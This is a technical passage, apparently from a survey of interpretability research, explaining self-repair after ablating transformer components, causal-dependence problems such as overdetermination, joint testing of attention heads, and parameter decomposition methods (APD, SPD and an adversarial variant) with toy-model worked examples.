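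Later layers compensated by changing their outputs. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLP layers normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance shifted with depth, and after ablations at layer 23 nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs.

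Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, which switches off random activations during training and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout, and the model still shows self-repair, so dropout is not necessary for it, although it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent itself sometimes breaks a component during training, which would make backups useful, but they did not test this.

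### Causes of self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. For many heads in the later layers of several model families, the parts of the network after the ablated head partly compensated for its removal. The amount of compensation varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

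Some of this compensation comes from the normalisation step before the unembedding rather than from any backup. This step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, one head supplies 1 of this, and ablating the head shrinks the stream by 5%. The remaining 9 becomes $9/0.95 \approx 9.47$, so the ablation lowers the logit by about 0.53 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they regard the figure as a rough guide.

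Ablating a part can also understate its effect because later parts often counteract earlier ones. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this counteraction. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. In another model, where they compared prompts, the neurons responsible varied between prompts.

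*Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that one of GPT-2 Small's negative name movers lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers already predict, if the token has appeared in the text before. When the heads making that prediction are ablated, this head has less to suppress, which partly offsets the ablation. This reduced suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task.

This kind of counteraction also happens without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, while removing it could make the next layer push in the direction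 of the missing contribution. Part of the self-repair in these models may therefore be a side effect of corrections they make all the time. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the backup name movers.

A complete account of a circuit should include backup heads, because they are a second mechanism, but not rescaling, which is a by-product of the ablation. Researchers can remove the rescaling by holding the normalisation factor at its value from the unablated run, which leaves the effect of the backup heads visible.

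### Causes that make no difference

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces these difficulties to the theory of causation that underlies ablation experiments. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis, building on Hume, proposed that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. An ablation tests the second condition.

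In the standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so its breaking doesn't depend on either throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if hers had missed.

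Backup heads resemble Billy's rock in the variant. They usually compensate only partly, so a researcher can often find the primary heads first, ablate them and see what becomes important. With true overdetermination, the researcher has no such starting point. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, where parallel contributions usually add up and so can be detected individually. A unit with no ablation effect may therefore still be a cause, but the argument doesn't show how often this happens.

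Mueller's other objection is that the last event in a chain may not depend on the first, even if each event depends on the one before it. Lewis regarded dependence as sufficient but not necessary for causation, and later counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences connected them. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, a circuit may contain an edge from A to B and another from B to the output even though changing A leaves the output the same.

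A search that keeps only units with a measurable effect on the output can leave intermediate steps unexplained. In one published circuit for continuing numbered lists, a feature that promotes the next item had no inputs. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the metric and found earlier features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Including every such local cause would make the circuit unreadable, so Mueller suggests using varied prompts to filter out causes that matter only in special cases.

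To find redundant causes, Mueller recommends both ablating units that are active and activating units that are not. This would handle the two networks at the start of this section, but it fails when they are combined:

$$y = \min(\max(a,b),\,c).$$

Removing $a$ from the clean run changes nothing because $b$ remains, and adding $a$ to the corrupted run changes nothing because $c$ is missing. The same is true of $b$. Testing components one at a time, by both removal and addition, therefore finds only $c$. To detect $a$, a researcher has to remove $a$ and $b$ together or add $a$ and $c$ together.

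### Testing units jointly

GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets of all sizes, and the number of sets doubles with each additional head. Researchers can test every pair in a model this small but not every set, so they need a way to choose which sets to test.

Even a few joint tests can change how we understand a circuit. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the interaction term from mediation analysis for every head in the name-completion task. Adding one name mover head to the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, the largest effect of any head. Removing the same head from the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest effect.

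Groups of heads interact too. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped while the circuit was intact, and ablating them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. After the circuit was ablated, they pushed the output toward the wrong name, so ablating them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08.

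In the same study, the label "backup" does not fit all of these heads equally well. Four of the eight backup name movers behave much like the primary ones. Three of these four had about the same effect whether or not the researchers had ablated the primary heads, so they work alongside the primary heads instead of replacing them. Another documented backup fits the label better because its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after the ablation.

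*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of tests by starting from a set of heads already known to matter. The method measures the effect of ablating each remaining head, once with the known set present and once with it removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of heads. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Starting from those three heads, the method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

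The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by ablating the name movers and looking for heads whose contribution grew. A more independent test held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs after the ablation, so they could not compensate. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were held instead. The method's main limitation is that the researcher must already know which set of components to remove.

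### Learning which sets to test

*Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) avoids this requirement. It borrows the idea of a witness, a circumstance the researcher holds fixed, from the study of actual causality, which asks what caused a particular event. If Billy's rock is fixed as missing the bottle, then whether the bottle breaks does depend on Suzy's throw. In a network, the researchers patch a set of heads and pin some later heads to their clean values so they cannot compensate. Without witnesses, removing the name movers as a group in the name-completion task had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. With witnesses, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60, so the name movers ranked first.

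A score that covers interactions should average over many sets of patched heads and many sets of witnesses. JuntaLearner, whose benchmark results appear in an earlier section, learns which sets are worth sampling:

1. Give every head a score of zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the $k$ heads with the highest totals. Draw several sets this way.
3. If using witnesses, pin some or all of the heads downstream of each set.
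4. Patch each set with corrupted values and measure the fall in the logit difference, averaged over a batch of prompt pairs.
5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that more damaging sets become more likely. Selection is all-or-nothing when the model runs, so the gradient comes from a smooth approximation to it.
6. Once the highest-ranked heads stop changing, or after a fixed number of steps, reduce $k$ and continue.
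7. Rank the heads by their gradients summed over training, after limiting the influence of any single step.

For Llama-3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the set size fell from 142 to 7. Starting with large sets makes interactions much easier to find, because a given pair of heads appears together in about one in 52 random sets of 142, but only about one in 25,000 sets of 7.

Patching heads one at a time takes one run per head for each prompt pair. JuntaLearner's compute is proportional to the number of training steps times the number of sets and prompt pairs per step, and doesn't depend on the number of heads. It is therefore faster than exact patching only in larger models, and was two to eight times slower on the two smaller ones.

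In the earlier comparison, researchers removed each method's top-ranked heads and measured the damage on five tasks in each of three models. They also measured faithfulness, and they subtracted the average damage to other tasks to see how specific each circuit was. The averages below give extra weight to small circuits, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Damage to the task | Faithfulness | Damage minus side effects |
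|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one configuration per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner did only about as well as exact patching of single heads on all three measures. The researchers chose that configuration by its scores on the same five tasks, so a lead of 0.01 means little. JuntaLearner had a clearer advantage on Llama, where it beat every other method on all three measures across the pooled tasks.

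The evidence that interactions matter comes mainly from comparing versions of JuntaLearner. According to a statistical model fitted to 572 training runs, shrinking sets gave better results than single heads on every language model and measure. Witnesses helped much less. Pinning all eligible heads lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen3-1.7B it raised specificity but lowered the other two scores. One likely reason is that a set containing both a primary head and its backup already exposes their joint effect, which leaves less for pinning to add.

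Because the search relies on sampling, it may miss important combinations. The amount of computation per step does not depend on the number of heads, but the number of steps needed might. The researchers allowed up to 150 steps on Llama and 90 on the smaller models. Their main experiments covered only attention heads, which are far fewer than a model's neurons or learned features.

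## Splitting a network's weights into components

The search methods described so far rank units that a researcher has already chosen, such as attention heads or learned features. Parameter decomposition learns its units from the network's weights. It treats all the weights as one long vector and writes this vector as a sum of parameter components, which are themselves vectors in the space of all the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for components with three properties:

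- Faithfulness: the components sum to the original weights.
- Minimality: on any one input, the network needs as few components as possible to produce its output.
- Simplicity: each component spans as few layers as possible and has a low rank within them.

Dropping any one of these requirements would allow a useless decomposition. A single component containing the whole network is faithful and minimal but not simple. One component per weight is faithful and very simple but not minimal, because almost every input needs a huge number of them. A set of small networks trained separately on different tasks could be minimal and simple, but their weights would not sum to the original weights, so they would explain a different network. This kind of faithfulness is stricter than a circuit's, which concerns only behaviour, because networks with different weights can behave identically.

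A component can span parts of several neurons, heads or layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but together they form a single vector. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

### Description length

The three properties come from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best description of some data is the shortest. Braun and colleagues apply it to what the network does on each input. To describe this, one lists the active components and how strongly each contributes. If there are $C$ components, naming one takes $\log_2 C$ bits. Let $\alpha$ be the number of bits needed to state a strength, and $r_c$ the rank of component $c$, summed over all the matrices it spans. The total cost on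 input $x$ is

$$L(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \left(\log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c\right).$$

Suppose there are 1,024 components and $\alpha$ is 8. Describing an active rank-one component takes 10 + 8 = 18 bits, so describing two takes 36. Merging them into one rank-two component reduces this to 10 + 16 = 26 bits, because the description needs only one 10-bit index. But inputs that use only one of the halves then also need 26 bits instead of 18. Merging therefore shortens the average description only if more than 4/9 of the inputs that use either half use both.

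The choice of $\alpha$ determines how finely the method divides the network. If $\alpha$ is zero, merging components always lowers the objective, so the whole network becomes one component. If it is very large, only rank-one components remain. Gradient descent can't minimise this objective directly because the number of active components and their ranks change in discrete steps, so practical methods minimise smoother substitutes.

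### Three features in two dimensions

A small network shows what a good decomposition looks like. It stores three features in two dimensions and then tries to recover them, by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x)$ with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W$ are vectors of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart, and each represents one feature.

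When only the first feature is present, $x$ is (1, 0, 0) and $W^\top W x$ is (1, −½, −½), so the output is (1, 0, 0). Multiplying the second column of $W$ by any number $m_2$ between 0 and 1, and the third by any number $m_3$ in the same range, changes the values before the ReLU to (1, −$m_2$/2, −$m_3$/2), but the output is still (1, 0, 0). Multiplying the first column by $m_1$ changes the first output to $m_1^2$, so halving that column cuts the first output to 0.25. The network therefore needs only the first column for this input. By symmetry, when either of the other features is present alone, the network needs only that feature's column.

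The natural components are therefore three matrices, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Each has rank one, since it reads one feature and writes one direction. They sum to $W$, although $W$ itself has rank two. Standard techniques such as singular value decomposition (SVD) produce no more pieces than the rank. One valid SVD of this matrix splits it into its two rows, which is a worse description:

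| Feature present | Columns needed | Rows needed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 2 |

With only the top row, for instance, the second feature produces the output (0, 0.25, 0.25) instead of (0, 1, 0).

The ReLU makes the split into columns possible. Ablating the unused columns changes the values before the ReLU, but those values are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. If the first two features are both fully present, the output is (½, ½, 0), and producing it requires both of their columns.

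### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), searches for components by gradient descent. Checking which components an input needs would require a forward pass for every combination of ablations, so APD estimates their importance from gradients. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and compute the gradient of each output with respect to the weights.
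2. Give each component $P_c$ an attribution, which estimates how much removing it would change the $d$ outputs:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial \theta}\cdot P_c\right)^2}.$$

3. Add up the components with the highest attributions and run the network with this sum as its weights. A setting called $k$ fixes the average number of components per input.
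4. Adjust the components to reduce a weighted sum of three losses.

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights $\theta$ and the sum of all the components. The minimality loss is the difference between the original output and the output from step 3. The simplicity loss is

$$\sum_{c \text{ selected}} \sum_{l,m} \lvert \lambda_{c,l,m} \rvert^p,$$

where the $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$'s matrix in layer $l$. A matrix's rank is the number of its singular values that aren't zero, and with $p$ below 1 the penalty favours a few large values over many small ones. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the selected components to reproduce activations inside the network, because components could otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

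In the three-feature network, the attributions on the first feature are about 1.15 for its own column and 0 for the others, so APD would select the right column. But the underlying gradient overestimates the effect of removing that column, predicting that the first output would drop by 2 when it actually drops by 1.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, which has the same form as the three-feature network plus a bias. The average cosine similarity between the components and the model's true columns was 0.998 with five features in two dimensions and 0.996 with forty features in ten. But the components were only 89% and 94% of the correct length, respectively.

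The researchers also trained a network with 50 neurons to compute $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 rarely active inputs. The network spreads each function over several neurons, and each neuron serves several functions. APD found a component for every function. Ablating half the components usually changed the output little if the components for the active inputs were kept, but ablating them caused large errors. Some components also partly computed the function for a second input, so ablating them sometimes caused errors even when their main input was inactive.

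Two problems kept APD from being used on larger models. One was that it needs a lot of computing resources, because each component can be as large as the whole network. For the princess model's 24 matrices, each component would contain about 28 million numbers. Braun and colleagues estimate that in the worst case the resources needed grow with the square of the number of weights, although restricting components to low ranks and few layers would reduce them.

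The other problem was sensitivity to settings, especially $k$. In the 100-function network, one input was active at a time on average. With $k$ at 1.28, APD often had to select more components than there were active inputs, and spread some functions over several components. With $k$ at 1, more components handled two functions each. For a language model, nobody would know the right value in advance. Training was fragile even on very small networks. The five-feature model needed a special adjustment to the attributions. For one network with hand-written weights, the reported result is a single favourable run out of many.

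### Stochastic parameter decomposition

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published a more practical method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. SPD splits each weight matrix $W^l$ separately into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l \,(V_c^l)^\top.$$

The subcomponent reads from the direction $V_c^l$ and writes to the direction $U_c^l$. Storing these two vectors takes far less memory than storing a full matrix. A subcomponent of one of the princess model's MLP matrices needs 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix has about 2.4 million. Subcomponents are also simple by construction, so SPD doesn't need a simplicity loss. However, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a mechanism spanning several ranks or layers appears as separate pieces that someone has to group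 afterwards.

SPD replaces attributions and $k$ with causal importance. A subcomponent's causal importance on an input, $g_c^l(x)$, is the smallest fraction of it that the network has to keep to preserve its output. At 0 the researcher can remove all of the subcomponent, at 0.95 up to 5% of it, and at 1 none of it. The output should stay the same for every combination of permitted ablations, including partial ones.

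Without that condition, a decomposition could have nothing to do with the network. For example, a network with a single weight of 1 could be split into components of 1, 5 and −5. They sum correctly, and the first alone always gives the right output, so completely ablating the other two seems harmless. But if the researcher keeps 30% of the second and 80% of the third, the weight becomes 1 + 1.5 − 4 = −1.5. The last two components only cancelled each other out and were never unused parts of the network. Braun and colleagues had described this loophole in the APD paper, but APD tests only one selection of components per input and does not directly rule it out.

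Measuring causal importance exactly would take too many ablations, so SPD trains a function to predict it. In the original version, each subcomponent has its own very small neural network, which takes as input the single number $h_c^l(x) = V_c^l \cdot a^l(x)$, where $a^l(x)$ is the activation vector entering the matrix. A final step limits the prediction to between 0 and 1. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which introduces a later method, treats this function as part of the component's description, along with the directions the component reads and writes.

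SPD trains the subcomponents and the importance functions together:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and store its outputs and the activations entering each matrix.
2. Predict every subcomponent's causal importance on every input.
3. Draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and compute its mask, $m = g + (1-g)\,r$. The mask is therefore equally likely to take any value between $g$ and 1.
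4. Multiply each subcomponent by its mask, add up the results to make new matrices $W'$, and run the network with them.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance functions to reduce four losses.

| Loss | Formula | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\big(W^l_{i,j}-\sum_c U^l_{i,c}V^l_{c,j}\big)^2$ | Subcomponents that sum to the original matrices |
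| Reconstruction | $\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} D\big(f(x\mid W'^{(s)}),\, f(x\mid W)\big)$ | The original output when every matrix is masked |
| Layerwise reconstruction | $\frac{1}{LS}\sum_{l}\sum_{s} D\big(f(x\mid W^1,\dots,W'^{l,(s)},\dots,W^L),\, f(x\mid W)\big)$ | The original output when one matrix is masked |
| Importance | $\sum_{l}\sum_{c}\lvert g_c^l(x)\rvert^p$ | Low causal importance wherever possible |

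Here $N$ is the number of weights, $L$ the number of matrices and $S$ the number of random masks drawn per step, for which one was enough. $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and is usually KL divergence for language models. The layerwise loss has the same aim as the main reconstruction loss but gives a less noisy training signal. The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}.$$

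In the three-feature network, suppose the first feature is present and all three columns have a predicted importance of 0.5. The first column's mask then falls between 0.5 and 1, so the first output falls between 0.25 and 1 when it should be 1. The reconstruction loss therefore pushes that column's importance up. The masks on the other two columns don't affect the output, so only the importance loss acts on their importance, and it pushes it down to 0.

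This design removes several causes of APD's fragility. Researchers don't have to guess how many components an input needs. They still have to choose $\beta_3$, but the results are less sensitive to that choice. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 usually has a mask above 0, so gradients still reach it and can correct a mistaken prediction. The penalty applies to importance rather than to the size of the weights, so it does not shrink the subcomponents.

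Random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination of ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the 2026 study of the princess model, therefore used adversarial masks.

Causal importance also differs from the effect of ablating a single subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues note that, because of self-repair, a network may still give the same output without a causally important subcomponent. The earlier network that outputs the larger of two activations is an example when the activations are equal and a separate subcomponent produces each. The two importances can't both be 0, because removing both subcomponents changes the output. The allowed solution with the lowest penalty gives one subcomponent an importance of 1 and the other 0. This correctly shows that the network needs at least one of them, but it labels one of two equal subcomponents as unimportant on that input.

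### Results on toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on APD's toy models and on some harder ones:

| Model | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | Similarity 0.998, length 89% | Similarity 1.000, length 99% |
| Forty features in ten dimensions | Similarity 0.996, length 94% | Similarity 1.000, length 101% |
| Five features, with an identity matrix in the middle | Failed | Seven subcomponents, as expected |
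| 100 functions on 50 neurons, input matrix | One component per function | One subcomponent per function |
| 100 functions on 50 neurons, output matrix | About one component per function | 50 subcomponents that act as one |
| 102 functions on 51 neurons in three layers | Too sensitive to settings | One component per function, across layers |

In the five-feature models, the researchers allowed SPD 20 subcomponents per matrix, and it reduced the superfluous ones to almost nothing.

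The identity matrix tests whether SPD divides a simple operation into needlessly specific pieces, as sparse autoencoders and transcoders can when they split features. This matrix passes the two hidden dimensions on unchanged, and every input requires both. SPD found five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix. These last two always act together, so a researcher can combine them into one rank-two component.

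The three-feature network shows why using more than two pieces would not help SPD. Suppose someone splits a two-dimensional identity matrix into three pieces, each of which reads and writes along one feature's direction. For the pieces to sum to the identity, each must have a strength of 2/3. When only the first feature is present, its own piece passes on two thirds of the signal and the other two supply the rest, so every input uses three pieces instead of two. Making each piece stronger would require extra pieces of the opposite sign to correct the sum, and random masks would partly switch these on and spoil the output.

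APD and SPD decompose the output matrix of the 100-function network differently. This matrix carries the outputs of the 50 neurons back to the residual stream. APD split it into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents, many of which are important whichever input is active, so Bushnaq and colleagues interpret the whole matrix as a single rank-50 component. They attribute APD's result to a poor choice of $k$.

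SPD's answer is more plausible. Nothing after the output matrix can remove interference the way the ReLU does in the three-feature network, so ablating pieces that belong to other functions would change the result. SPD's components also matched the neurons' original contributions more closely than APD's did. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure which answer was correct, so this result does not show SPD recovering a solution known in advance.

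The result also depends on $\beta_3$. When Bushnaq and colleagues set it too high, SPD split the output matrix into roughly one piece per function, much as APD had. They could tell something was wrong because the reconstruction losses were high and the importances of the main subcomponents fell well below 1. Researchers could use the same signs to choose $\beta_3$ for a network whose mechanisms they don't know. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest inserting an identity matrix into a large model and checking whether SPD recovers it as one component.

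In the two- and three-layer networks, SPD found components that combined neurons from every layer. These results varied with the random seed, possibly because some starting values were unfavourable. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents also made the neurons' contributions systematically too large, which the researchers could not explain.

The toy results are good evidence that the method can recover mechanisms in superposition, but weaker evidence about language models. Every toy network was trained on inputs that were rarely active and independent of one another, and most had an obvious division into one mechanism per input. A language model may have mechanisms that are active on almost every input, or that overlap in more complicated ways.

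### Extending the method to transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to text. The original importance functions look at one token position at a time. In a phrase such as "the river bank, the bank manager", a subcomponent that reads "bank" might receive the same input at both positions. It would then have to be given the same importance at both, although only the second "bank" is likely to help predict what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith therefore placed a small attention layer before the importance functions, so that the predicted importance can depend on other positions.

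They first decomposed a transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Its input is a sequence of random tokens in which one special token appears twice, the second time at the end. The model has to output the token that followed the special token's first appearance. This takes the same two steps as the induction heads described earlier. In the first layer, the position after the special token attends to it. In the second, the final position attends to that position and copies its token.

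| Matrix | Subcomponents used, layer 1 | Subcomponents used, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 1 |
| Key | 1 | 1 |
| Value | 1 | 11 |

The subcomponents were important mostly at the positions where the two-step process needs them. It also makes sense that the second layer's value matrix has more subcomponents, eleven in total, because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128, and a single direction can't easily distinguish so many. About five of the eleven were active at a time.

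The first-layer key subcomponent appeared to match each token with the position just after it. Christensen and Smith tested this by removing position information from the query, and attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09, as expected. Masking reproduced the second layer's attention pattern closely (KL divergence 0.002), but the first layer's less closely (0.385). This may be because the training loss covered only the prediction at the last position, which leaves attention elsewhere in the first layer largely unconstrained.

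Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2 Small, using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Most of the model is irrelevant to these sentences, so SPD can write a new mechanism into otherwise idle weights, such as a direct path to "golf" in the last layer, instead of finding the mechanism the model uses. To discourage this, they added losses that replace only a random subset of the layers with their masked versions. A mechanism invented in one layer then often has to work with the original weights in other layers, or is absent because its own layer wasn't replaced.

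The resulting decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Three of them stood out in the first MLP layer, two that were active only on parts of "Kobe Bryant" and one that was active only on "Woods". To test a subcomponent with write direction $\hat u$ and read direction $\hat v$, both scaled to length one, the researchers removed that connection from the original matrix:

$$W \leftarrow W - (\hat u^\top W \hat v)\,\hat u \hat v^\top.$$

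Removing the "Woods" connection made "golf" much less likely and had little effect on the basketball sentence or on a set of 100 other facts. The edited model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". For "basketball", removing the connections for both the first and last name had the largest effect.

Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the model stores these facts. Their edits show that the first MLP layer contributes something specific to each athlete, but that contribution could be a step in recognising the name rather than the link to a sport. The reversed prompt doesn't settle this, because it requires the model to produce "Tiger Woods" without first reading the name. Asking the edited model for other facts about Woods would be a better test.

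They also found that the model could still name Bryant's sport after they zeroed the entire MLP layer where editing this fact worked best. They regard this as conclusive evidence that the fact is not stored there, but later layers can compensate for a missing one, so the layer could still hold one of several copies of the fact. The result does support Hase and colleagues' finding that a good place to edit a fact need not be where the model stores it.

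Decomposing a model on a few chosen examples is still attractive because it takes much less compute than decomposing it on all the data. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) develops this approach into a method for finding only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data.

### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) also looks for directions in the space of all the weights, but does not require them to sum to the network's weights. The method pairs each input with another random input, measures the distance between the network's outputs on the two, and computes the gradient of this distance with respect to the weights. It then learns a set of low-rank directions such that a few of them approximately reproduce each pair's gradient.

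On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, the method produced one direction per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories into 100 directions. Most seemed to have a recognisable role, such as completing "Thank" with "you", but the reconstruction error was 40%. The researchers did little tuning, and 100 directions may have been too few. The method also relies on gradients at the network's current weights, which describe the effects of small changes and may not predict what happens when a researcher removes a mechanism completely.

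## Decomposing a whole language model under worst-case ablation

Stochastic parameter decomposition checks which pieces of a network's weights the network needs to process an input by ablating the other pieces at random. For the princess model, Braun and colleagues added an optimiser that searches for the most damaging ablations. They call the new method adversarial parameter decomposition and abbreviate it as VPD, because APD already referred to their first method.

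### Why removing all the unimportant pieces together is too weak a test

Removing all the unimportant pieces together would not reveal the problem with the earlier split of a weight into 1, 5 and −5, because the 5 and −5 cancel. Contributions to an output can cancel in the same way. If three pieces add 2, 5 and −5 to a score, removing the last two together leaves the score at 2, but removing only the 5 gives −3 and removing only the −5 gives 7. Braun and colleagues therefore count both of the cancelling pieces as important. They call a decomposition mechanistically faithful if it meets the stochastic method's requirement on every input, meaning that any combination of full or partial ablations of the unimportant pieces preserves the output.

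A decomposition can pass the weaker test on every training input and still explain nothing. For each training text, someone could invent a component that produces the right output on its own, and label it important for that text only. They could then add a final component, equal to the original weights minus all the others, and label it unimportant for every text. These components sum to the network's weights, and each training text still gets the right output when all but one of them are removed. But they are only a look-up table of the training data, which can be built without looking inside the network and has no entry for a new text. This decomposition fails the stricter test because leaving a few of the other components switched on would add unrelated weights and ruin the output.

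Braun and colleagues also want to combine explanations of single inputs into more general ones. Suppose that a set of components $S_1$ reproduces the output on $x_1$, and a set $S_2$ reproduces it on $x_2$. In a mechanistically faithful decomposition, the two sets together should still work on both inputs:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2).$$

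An account of how the model chooses "her" and an account of how it closes brackets could then form part of one larger account.

### Finding the worst masks

Random masks can miss flaws of this kind. For example, suppose a model has 100 pairs of unimportant pieces, and in each pair one piece adds 0.1 to a score and the other subtracts 0.1. If each piece keeps a random fraction of its strength, most of the errors cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.4. Removing every positive piece and keeping every negative one would move it by 10. Braun and colleagues found that when they trained decompositions with random masks alone, the worst permitted masks made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

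VPD keeps the stochastic method's masks, $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, where $g$ is a subcomponent's importance, but an adversary sets $r$, called the source. It does this by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the sources in the direction that increases the error. The adversary controls only the sources, so it can't change the mask of a subcomponent whose importance is 1.

Suppose the +5 and −5 pieces both have importance 0, and the adversary uses a step size of 0.02 to maximise the squared error in the score.

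| Step | Mask on +5 | Mask on −5 | Score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 20.25 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25 |

Training then has to remove the error. If the two pieces are exact opposites, training can shrink both to zero without changing the total weights. If they cancel only on this input, training has to label both important.

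### The training procedure

VPD splits each weight matrix $W^l$ into rank-one subcomponents $U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top$ and a remainder,

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top,$$

so that the pieces always sum exactly to the original weights. The remainder's importance is fixed at 0, which lets the masks remove any fraction of it. If it contained a computation that the model needed, the output would suffer. Each training step begins like a step of the stochastic method, by running the original model, here on 64 passages of 512 tokens, and predicting every subcomponent's importance. It then continues as follows:

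1. Draw random sources for a random selection of the matrices, run the model with the resulting masks, and measure the KL divergence from the original output.
2. Update the adversary's sources three times by gradient ascent, keeping them between 0 and 1, and measure the divergence under the adversarial masks.
3. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance function to reduce the total loss.

The adversary keeps its sources from one batch to the next instead of starting again. This saves computation and discourages masks that work on only one passage.

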